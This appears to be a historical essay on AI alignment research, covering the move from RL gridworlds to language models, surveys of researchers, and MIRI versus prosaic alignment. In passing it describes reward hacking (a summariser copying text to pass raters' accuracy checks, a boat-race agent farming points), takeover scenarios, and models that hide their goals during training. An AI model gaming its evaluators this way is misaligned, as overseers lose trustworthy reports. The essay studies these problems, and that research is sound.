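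Ziegler and colleagues suggested two explanations. The first was that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the people comparing summaries had been told to penalise mistakes but not copying. When the researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries from each of the two sets, 26 and 29 of the trained model's were accurate, compared with 6 in each set for the original model. But this doesn't explain why people preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. The second explanation was that some of them may have been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to pass that test.

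Much the same thing happened in the boat race gridworld, where the agent collected points without completing laps. The Pong problem also recurred with language models. When the researchers collected all the comparisons from the original model before training began, the resulting summaries were often inaccurate, although the style tasks were little affected. Experience with RL agents had therefore prepared researchers for some of the ways training a language model could go wrong.

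One new mistake was a programming error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for drifting. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. With both reversed, the model still wrote natural English but was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

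They blamed the disappointing summaries mainly on the quality of the comparisons, which people had been making continuously while the model trained, and planned to collect comparisons in batches in future. OpenAI's next paper on the subject, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, did so. It appeared in September 2020, a few months after GPT-3, so counting papers by date would make it look like a response to the new model. But the plan to improve the method had been published a year earlier, and Nisan Stiennon was a lead author of both papers. According to Filan, Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

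The same sequence of comparisons, reward model and RL later became common in training language models. *BabyStories* (2023) used it for small story-writing models, and *Llama 2* (2023) used it for Meta's chat models.

Research on side effects and safe exploration was harder to apply to language models, because a model that only writes summaries cannot break a vase or fall into water. These problems become relevant again when developers let a language model take actions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returned to the gridworlds for such agents, including the off switch, the boat race and the tomatoes.

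### How much of the research used language

No database of the period sorts safety papers by whether they used language. The *‘AI safety’ tag* on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern allows a rough estimate, since it lists works on the subject roughly by date. The table counts the list's technical works from 2016 to mid-2020, judged by their titles, and leaves out journalism, forecasts, essays and literature reviews.

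| Year | Technical works | About language |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 6 | 0 |
| 2018 | 11 | 0 |
| 2019 | 15 | 4 |
| First half of 2020 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 4 (11%) |

The four are the GPT-2 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, a paper on learning social norms from stories, one on detecting fake news written by language models, and OpenAI's report on how to release such models.

One reader selected these works, and the share depends on which ones are counted. About a dozen of the 38 are mostly mathematical or conceptual, and removing them raises the share to 15%. Concern about catastrophic risk may not have motivated the two papers on stories and fake news, and removing only those two lowers the share to 6%.

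The list also omits some important papers: the two preference papers from 2017 and 2018, *Inverse Reward Design*, *SafeLife 1.0*, the reward modelling agenda, the first papers on debate and amplification, and the 2019 experiment with debaters that quote from a text. Adding them brings the total to 46. Five of the 46 used language in their experiments, which is still 11%. The count rises to seven, or 15%, if it includes the first debate and amplification papers because of what they were designed for.

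A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 10% of ML-based safety papers before mid-2020 used language, though anything from 5 to 15% would fit the evidence. Gwern was an early believer in scaling up language models, so the list is unlikely to underrepresent papers about them.

None of the 20 works from 2016 to 2018 was about language, but four of the 15 from 2019 were. The numbers are small, but safety researchers appear to have begun turning to language models around the time of GPT-2, more than a year before GPT-3.

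## What surveys reveal about researchers' beliefs

Nobody seems to have published a poll from 2017 to 2021 on which research agendas people in the AI risk field found promising, or how likely they thought prosaic AGI was. A few individuals published their own opinions. Critch scored ten research areas in 2020, and an Open Philanthropy official gave MIRI's main approach about a 10% chance of helping significantly. These opinions can't show what most researchers believed.

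A poll of AI risk researchers in 2018 would not have been hard to design. *Expert Survey* (2025) had specialists rate areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two ratings to get a score out of 25. Monitoring language model agents, for example, got 4.67 × 4.22, or 19.7. Similar scores from the 2018 researchers for logical induction, reward learning and amplification would show directly how central they thought prosaic alignment was.

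The available evidence consists of one survey of machine learning researchers in general, some interviews with safety researchers, and two surveys of the AI risk field conducted after GPT-3.

### Machine learning researchers in 2019

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. As they reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 524 people (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% thought AI safety research should get more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016.

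A change of definition may explain some of this increase. The 2016 survey described safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included long-term existential risks, formal verification and policy. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues described it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, with interpretability and robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs among the examples. Someone who thought existential risk was far-fetched could easily support all of this work.

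Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition after consulting machine learning researchers who worked on safety. All three new examples are topics in ML-based safety research, and none is close to agent foundations. This slightly supports the machine learning account, though a survey of people who publish at NeurIPS would naturally use examples they would recognise.

About 15% of respondents, almost 80 people, called themselves very familiar with AI safety research, the option for people who had, for example, worked on it. The headcounts from a year earlier give only about 88 technical safety researchers in the whole AI risk field, including part-timers, so many of these respondents were probably thinking of adjacent ML research.

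Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics (80% against 68%) and doctoral students (33% against 20%). Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of worrying bias. But they compared only public information such as workplaces and citations, so they could not tell whether people who cared about safety were more likely to reply.

The survey shows that ML-based safety research had a large, sympathetic audience before GPT-3. It provides almost no evidence of what respondents thought about prosaic alignment, because someone can want more reliable image recognition without having any opinion about AGI.

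### Interviews with safety researchers in 2019

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, asked a much smaller group more relevant questions. In 2019 its staff interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. Three were safety researchers: Christiano, Shah and Gleave, then a doctoral student at CHAI. The other two, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson, worked outside the field.

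In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave gave a 10 to 20% chance that small variants of existing techniques would lead to AGI. He thought existing systems lacked a good solution for memory, needed enormous amounts of data, and struggled to apply what they had learned in simulation to the real world. He could not imagine one simple trick that would fix all of these problems. AI had also gone through many fashions, and he thought it would be surprising if the latest one happened to be right.

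His estimate was higher, at 40–50%, under a looser definition that allowed completely different algorithms as long as a typical AI researcher of 2019 could read a doctoral thesis describing the AGI without too much work. Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI is closer to the narrow one, since a completely different algorithm would not extend current techniques.

Shah thought existing techniques had a better chance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a 30 to 40% chance that they would produce AGI within two decades. He meant that developers would still be using deep learning and something like gradient descent, and that machine learning would not, in hindsight, have made a U-turn. He put the chance of AGI within two decades by any route at about 50%. His figures imply a 60 to 80% chance that AGI would be prosaic if it came that soon, which fits Christiano's argument that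 AGI is more likely to be prosaic if it comes early. But Shah called the estimates very uncertain, and when the interviewers asked about computing power, he said that perhaps he should lower them.

Shah's estimate is well above the 10% in Christiano's case for prosaic alignment, and Gleave's narrow estimate starts at 10%. Gleave, like Christiano, could therefore have good reason to study prosaic alignment while thinking AGI would probably need something new.

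The interviews also bear on the wrong-target account. Shah imagined developers training one system on a huge variety of tasks, probably by reinforcement learning, though he added that it might just be a lot of unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. Language models get most of their abilities this way. Gleave thought it plausible that unsupervised learning would do "a lot of heavy lifting" for safety, perhaps by giving AI systems concepts similar to people's. So in August 2019, reinforcement learning was still Shah's first guess, but neither he nor Gleave had ruled out something closer to the language models that followed.

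All three safety researchers disagreed with MIRI. Gleave gave a 10% chance that alignment was hard in the way MIRI's researchers argued. He described their view, in what he admitted was a bit of a caricature, as the claim that any system not designed from mathematical principles would be unsafe. If they were right, he thought there was probably nothing anyone could do, though he considered their point of view productive for identifying problems. Shah had less faith than MIRI in crisp formal definitions of intelligence and in proofs that an AI system is safe. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports that Christiano did not think there was good enough evidence for confident pessimism.

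Christiano also told the interviewers that very few machine learning researchers agreed with MIRI's intuitions about how hard the problem was, or even understood them. He said the same of most people in effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the work on AI risk, even those who had tried hard to understand. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, quotes this remark but explains that AI Impacts had sought out optimists to interview. Their disagreement with MIRI is unsurprising and doesn't show how many other people in the field disagreed.

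Gleave and Shah both told AI Impacts that they wanted to understand other researchers' views better. Gleave wished he knew what people in the safety community thought and why they worked on safety. If someone at CHAI did not know this in 2019, later recollections of what "the field" believed deserve some caution, whichever account they support.

### Risk scenarios in August 2020

In August 2020, about two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. They published the main results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause.

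The last column of the table is not from the survey. It lists the kinds of work that bear most directly on each scenario.

| Scenario | What happens | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world | Agent foundations and prosaic alignment |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they later fail catastrophically | Prosaic alignment, including mesa-optimisation |
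| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about | Prosaic alignment, including reward learning, amplification and debate |
| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse | Governance |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Governance |

No scenario was a clear favourite. The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", while the means were 15 to 18% and 25%, respectively. Individual answers varied much more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

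These results seem at first to favour prosaic alignment. The scenarios about influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals both come from an essay by Christiano and describe what could go wrong when people train AI systems. Their mean probabilities add up to 30 to 36%, compared with 15 to 18% for "Superintelligence". Christiano's scenarios therefore make up roughly two thirds of the probability that respondents gave to misaligned AI taking control of the future.

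But this result doesn't show which agenda respondents preferred. Two of the three scenarios about misaligned AI were Christiano's, so respondents with no preference at all would have produced the same result. The "Superintelligence" scenario also doesn't specify how developers built the AI, so it could be a neural network trained by gradient descent. MIRI's researchers worried about training too, as their argument from evolution shows.

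One of the survey's organisers confirmed that they had not meant to find out what respondents thought of different interventions. The organiser added that another recent survey included questions about interventions. This may have been Bensinger's 2021 survey, which has a question about the amount of technical research but none about agendas.

The survey question on changes of mind is more useful. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found that 69% of respondents, or about 52 people, had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. That scenario resembles the argument with which Yudkowsky and Bostrom launched the field. By January 2019, according to *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), several people had publicly disputed parts of that argument. Shah and others questioned whether advanced AI would behave like an agent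 that maximises expected utility, and Christiano and Hanson disputed the argument's account of how quickly AI would become more intelligent. Hanson also told AI Impacts in 2019 that more people seemed to be distancing themselves from the idea of a very sudden takeover.

Most of these 52 people had probably changed their minds before GPT-3, which was only about two months old at the time of the survey. This is evidence against the idea that researchers held on to the founding argument until language models arrived. It is weaker evidence about their views on agent foundations, because someone could find a sudden takeover less likely and still value the mathematics. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also warned that respondents might simply have come to think other scenarios would happen first.

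The survey included both technical researchers and people who worked on policy and strategy. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the full results, which were not public at the time. He reported that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried somewhat more about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The differences looked to him like roughly 10% versus 15%, so a survey of technical researchers alone would probably have given Christiano's scenarios and "Superintelligence" slightly higher averages.

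Alexander also reported that respondents' median estimates of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe were about 10%, and about 25% if people in the field did no further work to prevent it. Respondents therefore thought the field's work was valuable, but the question covered safety and governance work together.

The sample left out many of the people who mattered most to the dispute about agendas. OpenAI and DeepMind were not on the list of organisations surveyed. MIRI was, but only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer (2%) worked there. By the 2020 headcounts, MIRI employed 15 to 40% of technical researchers.

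### Two questions about risk in May 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a much shorter survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) replied. He asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically worse than it could have been.

| Reason | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
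| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | About 40% |

For the question about research, Bensinger asked people to compare our future with one in which civilisation makes an enormous effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work on technical safety for 200 years before anyone builds AGI. A high answer means the respondent thinks such an effort would make a great difference. It doesn't show whether they would want those researchers to prove theorems or train models.

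Bensinger invited people from more of the relevant organisations than Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had. His list included MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy, as well as people who had recently left OpenAI. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, though some of the seventeen who gave no affiliation may have worked there. Like the 2020 survey, this one included both strategy and technical researchers.

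MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than other respondents. The five who said they worked there gave a mean probability of 80% that AI systems would fail to do what the people deploying them intended. The mean was 28% among the 22 who named another organisation, and 21% among those at OpenAI. Leaving out the five from MIRI would lower the survey's overall mean from about 40% to about 35%.

This fits Christiano's remark to AI Impacts that few people shared MIRI's view of the problem. However, five people are a small sample, and very worried people may have been more willing to answer a colleague's survey. Respondents could also be pessimistic without having confidence in agent foundations, since someone who expects alignment to fail may have little confidence in any agenda.

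Bensinger could also compare the answers with a guess he had made in 2017, after talking to a researcher he trusted outside MIRI. He had guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind thought there was more than a 10% chance of a permanent and drastic loss because researchers failed to solve a technical safety problem. So in 2017 Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, believed that most safety researchers at the machine learning laboratories also took the technical problem seriously, however much they disagreed about how to solve it.

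Four years later, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) answered above 10% on the similar question about research, as did 10 of the 15 technical researchers (67%). Bensinger thought the gap partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also cast some doubt on his original guess. Chance could also explain the gap, because the sample was so small. If 80% of technical researchers held this view, a random sample of 15 would include ten or fewer who held it about one time in six.

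## Why agent foundations may have looked larger than it was

People outside the AI risk field had to judge it by what they could read, and much of that came from MIRI and its circle. That group wrote on public websites, while researchers at companies and universities mostly published at machine learning conferences. A group with a quarter of the researchers could therefore have looked like most of the field.

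### From MIRI's forum to the Alignment Forum

Much of the public discussion of AI risk took place on LessWrong, a website that began with essays Yudkowsky had written for an earlier blog. In March 2015, MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public after several months of private use. This site was more technical and was for work on the problems in MIRI's agenda. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists eight of the first posts, and at least four are about decision theory.

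By 2018 the people running the two sites wanted something broader. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, they called agent foundations "one particular paradigm" and wrote that researchers in other paradigms needed to be in touch with each other. The Alignment Forum officially launched that October with 50 to 100 members, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and FHI as well as MIRI. It opened with three series of introductory posts: one by two MIRI researchers, one compiled by Shah on learning human values, and one by Christiano on iterated amplification. Anyone who started with these would have seen agent foundations as one approach among three.

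MIRI built the forum that preceded the AI Alignment Forum for agent foundations. According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the developers imported all the content from the old forum before shutting it down. Someone who browses the archive to see what alignment research was like in 2015 will find many posts from the old forum but not most of that year's conference papers.

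On the first day of the beta, one reader asked why there were suddenly so many posts. The MIRI Summer Fellows, participants in a training programme, had spent the day writing up their ideas. The organisers had not expected so many to finish, since the previous year's programme had produced about two posts.

Every post on the Alignment Forum also appeared automatically on LessWrong, which had a much larger readership. A paper by DeepMind's safety team appeared on LessWrong only if someone decided to post about it.

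### How much of the writing was theory

Counting articles can greatly exaggerate the size of a group that writes many short ones. Suppose 13 theorists each write ten forum posts a year, while 37 other researchers work in teams and produce 20 papers between them. The theorists would make up 26% of the researchers but write 87% of the articles.

The real difference seems to have been much smaller. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from a preprint server, where researchers post work before formal publication. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and an algorithm to sort the articles into five clusters. They named the clusters after looking at the articles and the most prolific authors.

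| Cluster | Articles | Share of total | Share by the cluster's five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (concepts and formal theory) | 988 | 31% | Up to 45% |
| Value alignment (understanding and learning human preferences) | 670 | 21% | Up to 25% |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | 19% | Up to 13% |
| Agent alignment (mostly reinforcement learning) | 567 | 18% | Up to 29% |
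| AI governance | 383 | 12% | Up to 18% |

The shares are approximate because the clusters add up to 3,201 articles, more than the two sources contributed. The last column gives upper limits because some of the authors wrote articles together.

Agent foundations made up 35% of the articles outside governance, which the headcounts of technical researchers also exclude. MIRI accounted for about a quarter of those researchers in September 2018. A few prolific writers may explain most of this gap, since the foundations share falls to about 28% without the five most prolific authors in each cluster.

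Not all of these writers worked at MIRI. Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote 154 of the foundations articles, while Scott Garrabrant, the most prolific author at MIRI, wrote 95. The cluster also includes conceptual work that would not usually count as agent foundations, so 35% is probably too high for agent foundations alone.

But these figures cover the whole decade to 2022, and Kirchner and colleagues found that agent foundations was the field's oldest branch, so its share was probably higher before GPT-3. Its share was also higher on the forum than in the whole collection, because most of the theory appeared there and most of the applied research as preprints. If every foundations article was a forum post, they made up 46% of the forum's posts.

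Kirchner and colleagues also found that they had missed a lot of machine learning research. They had started from Riedel and Deibel's database and added papers very cautiously, so the number of preprints seemed to collapse after 2019 while the forum kept growing. They then trained a program to recognise alignment papers, ran it on the preprint server's AI section, and found another 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had collected by hand.

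If none of the extra papers belonged in the foundations cluster, its share of the enlarged collection was only 13%. But many of them were probably adjacent ML research, because the program would score an alignment paper higher than one that an alignment paper merely cited only about 75% of the time. The true share is therefore somewhere between 13 and 31%, so the collection Kirchner and colleagues had before this search made theory look more prominent than it was.

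Of the 94 forum members Leech counted, he knew of 37 who worked on safety full time. MIRI supplied 54% of these full-time researchers if all 20 or so of its researchers were among them, and 27% if only ten were. MIRI's policy of keeping research private makes the higher figure unlikely, but someone who learned about the field through the forum could easily have thought MIRI was about half of it.

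The forum's membership also changed quickly. *Welcome & FAQ!* reports that several hundred researchers had contributed by the time the forum was nearly three years old. A reader who joined in 2021 therefore saw a different mix of people from the 94 whom Leech counted.

### First impressions

Someone who became interested in AI risk in 2014 could read *Superintelligence*, LessWrong and MIRI's website, but had few other places to get an overview. Larks's annual reviews began in 2016, and *Timeline of AI safety* dates the Alignment Newsletter, in which Shah summarised new research, to 2018. Organisations continued to differ in how much they wrote for the public long after that. Kirchner and colleagues collected 479 items from MIRI's website and 10 from the blog of DeepMind's safety team. Many of MIRI's items were probably news and fundraising posts, but newcomers also learned what the field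 was doing from them.

Nobody seems to have asked newcomers at the time what they read first. The best indirect evidence comes from the August 2020 survey, in which most respondents had come to find the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely. This suggests that many had started with something close to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument. But *Superintelligence* is a work of philosophy and strategy, and a reader could finish it very worried about AI without learning any decision theory or concluding that researchers should work on it.

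The newsletter made the field easier to follow but covered only part of it. Shah called Larks's review for 2020 "a stark demonstration" of how much research the newsletter had left out. If one of the best-informed readers in the field missed so much, other people's impressions could easily have been wrong.

The missing research may not have been mostly machine learning. Shah explained that the newsletter concentrated on technical alignment, while Larks covered many organisations working on existential risk. Much of the difference was therefore in subjects other than technical alignment. The newsletter could even have made agent foundations look smaller than it was, since Shah did not follow decision theory closely.

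### Sorting old research into present camps

In the mid-2020s, an organiser of a conference on mathematical alignment research complained of an "alignment culture war" between theorists and the mainstream. People who know the field from such arguments may assume that the same two camps existed ten years earlier.

The first posts on MIRI's 2015 agent foundations forum are hard to classify as either agent foundations or prosaic alignment. Christiano wrote one on how a system could improve itself and remain stable, and Patrick LaVictoire wrote another on goal stability in machine learning. Sorting by forum would count both as agent foundations, even though LaVictoire's was about machine learning, while sorting by author would move Christiano's to prosaic alignment.

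Rice lists at least a dozen people under both MIRI and one or more of OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and Ought. They include Leike, Krakovna, Stuart Russell and Nisan Stiennon, a lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarising text. The database includes any kind of affiliation, so some of these people may only have advised or visited MIRI. Counting everyone with a connection to MIRI as a theorist would misclassify several of the leading machine learning researchers.

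Even the people running the Alignment Forum divided the field differently in 2018 from how many people do now. They asked those invited to the beta how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). The 34 who replied gave an average of 4.4 to theory "typical of MIRI or CHAI" and 4.2 to machine learning research typical of OpenAI or DeepMind. They were almost equally interested in reading both, though the survey didn't measure which approach they thought would work.

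The question grouped CHAI with MIRI, although the machine learning account usually groups it with the companies. If Mindermann's count included CHAI's researchers, the two organisations together had 42 to 48% of the people who focused on safety in September 2018. Someone who remembers theorists as about half the field in 2018 may therefore be using the forum's categories. They would still be overstating the amount of theory, because much of CHAI's work was experimental and hardly any of it was agent foundations.

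The meaning of "prosaic" has also broadened. After Redwood Research and Anthropic had started work, someone deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics wrote that prosaic research was no longer neglected. The examples included getting models to cope with unfamiliar images and stopping chatbots from producing racist text, both of which companies had good commercial reasons to do. Comparing this broad category with the few people who did prosaic alignment in the strict sense in 2018 exaggerates the later change. Under the broad definition, prosaic research would look common in 2018 too.

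### Influence without numbers

A small group can still have a large influence if other researchers use its ideas. MIRI spent about half of the field's money in 2014, so people who remember agent foundations dominating that year are right. Many people who joined the field later had to decide whether they agreed with MIRI. Christiano's case for prosaic alignment is partly a reply to MIRI's arguments, and other researchers took up its aim of corrigibility.

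However, machine learning researchers might have found many of the same problems without any theorists. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, used the example of a robot that cleans houses. Suppose its programmers reward it for reducing dust. It may throw away dusty valuables or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so a company would have to find a better way to give it goals before selling it. On this argument, commercial pressure would eventually have led people to work on reward learning even if MIRI had never existed.

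That is more convincing for some problems than for others. The company would notice a ruined sofa on the first day. It would have much less reason to study whether a system that behaves well throughout training might have different goals, because the robot would appear to work perfectly. If agent foundations had influence out of proportion to its size, that influence was probably greatest on problems like this one.

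Kirchner and colleagues found little sign of a wide influence. *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, a shorter account of their study, described research on foundations as "insular", poorly connected to applied work and done by comparatively few people. They based this partly on the similarity of titles and abstracts, which is a poor way to detect borrowed ideas because a machine learning paper can take its problem from a theorist and describe it entirely in terms of rewards and neural networks. Part of the apparent isolation also came from gaps in their collection. When they added the 4,621 papers they had missed, some of the space between foundations and research on agents filled in, and the gap between the clusters seemed to narrow.

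### Testing influence with citations

Citations could help separate MIRI's influence from its size. One could sample ML-based safety papers from 2016 to mid-2020, find every reference to work by the AI risk field, and calculate MIRI's share. If this was well above MIRI's share of the field's researchers, its influence was out of proportion to its size. If the two were similar, its reputation probably owed more to how much it wrote in public. Fifty papers with ten such references each would give a random error of about two percentage points, or somewhat more because papers from the same team tend to cite the same work.

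The comparison has to account for the age of the cited work. Suppose half the references in a 2018 paper are to work from 2016 or earlier, when MIRI had perhaps 55% of the researchers, and half are to work from 2017 and 2018, when it had perhaps 30%. MIRI should then get about 43% of the references even if its work was no more influential than anyone else's. Comparing that 43% with MIRI's 26% share of researchers in September 2018 would wrongly suggest an outsized influence.

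One would also need to read the sentences around the references, because a paper that mentions MIRI once in its introduction, to show that people worry about AI, relies on MIRI's work much less than a paper that tests one of MIRI's definitions.

No count of this kind seems to have been published, but a cruder one is possible using the five well-known projects from outside MIRI discussed earlier: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, iterated amplification and the reward modelling agenda. MIRI's staff are known to have helped with one of the five, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which gives MIRI a share of 20%, slightly below its share of researchers in 2018. Using Rice's list instead would raise that share to 100%, because every project had at least one author whom Rice lists under MIRI (Christiano, Russell, Leike or Krakovna).

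## What the rise of language models showed about the earlier bets

People who say that language models vindicated prosaic alignment may mean any of four things:

- Developers built powerful AI by extending existing techniques.
- Developers adopted methods that came from prosaic alignment.
- Most safety researchers now work on language models.
- Prosaic alignment works, so people know how to align AI built this way.

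The evidence for the first two is good. The third is probably true, but it is weak evidence about how many people do prosaic alignment. Nobody has shown that the fourth is true, and even people who favour the approach think its present methods may fail.

### The forecast

In his 2016 post on prosaic AGI, Christiano wrote that a large neural network might reproduce fast human thinking. Developers could then connect it to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and train the whole system with some variant of RL, perhaps combined with imitation learning. Developers have since done something fairly close to this. They train a language model to continue human writing, which is a kind of imitation, and then train it further with RL.

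The passage came up again in June 2026, in the comments on *PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026), a forum post about how few people work on aligning superintelligence. One commenter wrote that five years earlier, people had assumed AGI would require fundamental insights into intelligence. Christiano replied that many theoretical alignment researchers had long believed language models could scale to AGI, and he quoted the passage from his own post, although it does not mention language models.

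Christiano also thought in 2018 that deep learning was somewhat less than 50% likely to continue all the way to human-level AI. He argued that the possibility was still worth preparing for, and that argument would gain support if deep learning did get there. Suppose one forecaster had given prosaic AGI a 45% chance and another 15%, the middle of Gleave's range in 2019. The arrival of prosaic AGI would favour the first forecaster by three to one, but both already had enough reason to work on prosaic alignment.

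The forecast does not settle Christiano's dispute with MIRI either, which was about whether anyone could align prosaic AGI.

People also disagree about whether any existing system counts as AGI, and safety researchers did not all accept the forecast after GPT-3. *Big Picture AI Safety*, from FAR AI, reports on interviews with 17 experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to describe the first AI that would be able to do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than people. Seven expected roughly a language model like GPT-4 with improvements, including software to help it make and carry out plans, while four expected something quite different.

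Those seven people were 41% of everyone interviewed, or 64% of those whose answers clearly leaned one way. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available. Two of the seven also thought researchers should concentrate on language models, regardless of how likely the models were to lead to human-level AI, because people can study them now. Christiano had made much the same argument in 2016.

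The doubters gave different reasons. Gleave thought developers might run out of training data before language models reached human level. Ryan Greenblatt, another expert, suspected that models would need to do some of their reasoning without words, as people do. Krueger gave a 60 to 80% chance that developers would build human-level AI primarily from deep learning, but thought it would probably have many components nobody had invented yet. These opinions predate the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

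### The methods

Learning from human comparisons is the clearest success of prosaic alignment. Researchers first tried it on Atari games and simulated robots, and it later became a standard part of training language models. By 2023 Anthropic was also using feedback from AI to make its model Claude less harmful, while still using human feedback to make it helpful.

Companies could add human feedback to the models they were already building, and it made those models more useful. This supports Christiano's view that a safety method has to work with the most competitive techniques available. But companies adopted only part of what he and his colleagues had proposed. They had people compare pairs of outputs, which works when a person can tell which output is better. Amplification and debate were meant to help when nobody can tell, and debate was still a research topic in 2026.

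Adoption by companies is also weak evidence that a method will make powerful AI safe. One theorist illustrated this with an imaginary chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. The executive meets two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while Paul's views, read loosely, sometimes allow it. Whichever of them is right, the executive adopts Paul's views, and the version that spreads through the company is even more compatible with racing than what Paul believes.

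In *What just happened?*, Ngo goes further and argues that "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading AI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety, and that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. In his view, alignment researchers contributed significantly to the scaling of language models and to ChatGPT. If he is right, companies' use of these methods shows that the methods were good for building AI, which is not what the researchers had set out to prove.

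One reader replied that capabilities may have been much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it, so it is unclear whether any feasible strategy would have produced much more alignment progress for each advance in capabilities. Another expected many readers to think the world is better off with Anthropic, because a leading company that worries about AI takeover probably does more alignment research than the company that would have taken its place.

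### The field since 2021

McAleese's estimates for 2025 are too unreliable to extrapolate back to the years before GPT-3, but they are useful for 2025 itself. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that active technical organisations had 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs), about twice his estimate for 2022. The table shows total FTEs for each category he assigned to the organisations.

| Category | FTEs | Share |
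|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of what models can do and how they behave | 100 | 17% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 14% |
| RL safety | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned AI could do) | 11 | 2% |
| Alignment of several AI systems together | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
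| Everything else | 30 | 5% |

Only 14% of these people worked at organisations that McAleese put under language model safety. But evaluations, interpretability and control also deal largely with language models, as does a group of four that monitors models' written reasoning. Adding these brings the total to 319 people, or 53%. The miscellaneous category is mostly experimental research on subjects such as supervision and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and including it would raise the share to 84%. Most technical safety researchers therefore probably work on language models now, though McAleese did not measure this directly.

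McAleese's total may be much too low. He counted 30 people on Google DeepMind's safety team, but one commenter thought it had more than 40, and another was surprised by how few he had counted there and at Anthropic. A third noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might still be undercounting by 50 to 100%. If most of the missing people work at AI companies, the share for agent foundations is smaller than 1%.

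The fall in agent foundations' share shown in this table, from about a quarter of the field to almost nothing, is mainly due to growth elsewhere. In September 2018, MIRI had only about 13 of the field's roughly 50 researchers. If 13 people had still been working on agent foundations in 2025, they would have made up just 2% of the 604 FTEs. About 470 of those FTEs, or 78%, were at organisations founded in 2021 or later.

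The categories do not show who does prosaic alignment either. McAleese lists the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, as four people doing theoretical research. But Christiano explained under *PSA* that ARC's methods are meant for language models. Counting only experimental organisations as prosaic would therefore exclude Christiano, who made the case for prosaic alignment.

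### Whether the approach works

Human feedback makes language models behave much better, but it depends on people being able to judge what a model has done. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, one researcher gave the example of a more capable model that proposes a complicated plan for a business, including a great deal of computer code. If people can't follow the plan, they can't tell whether it breaks the law, so they can't reliably train the model to obey the law.

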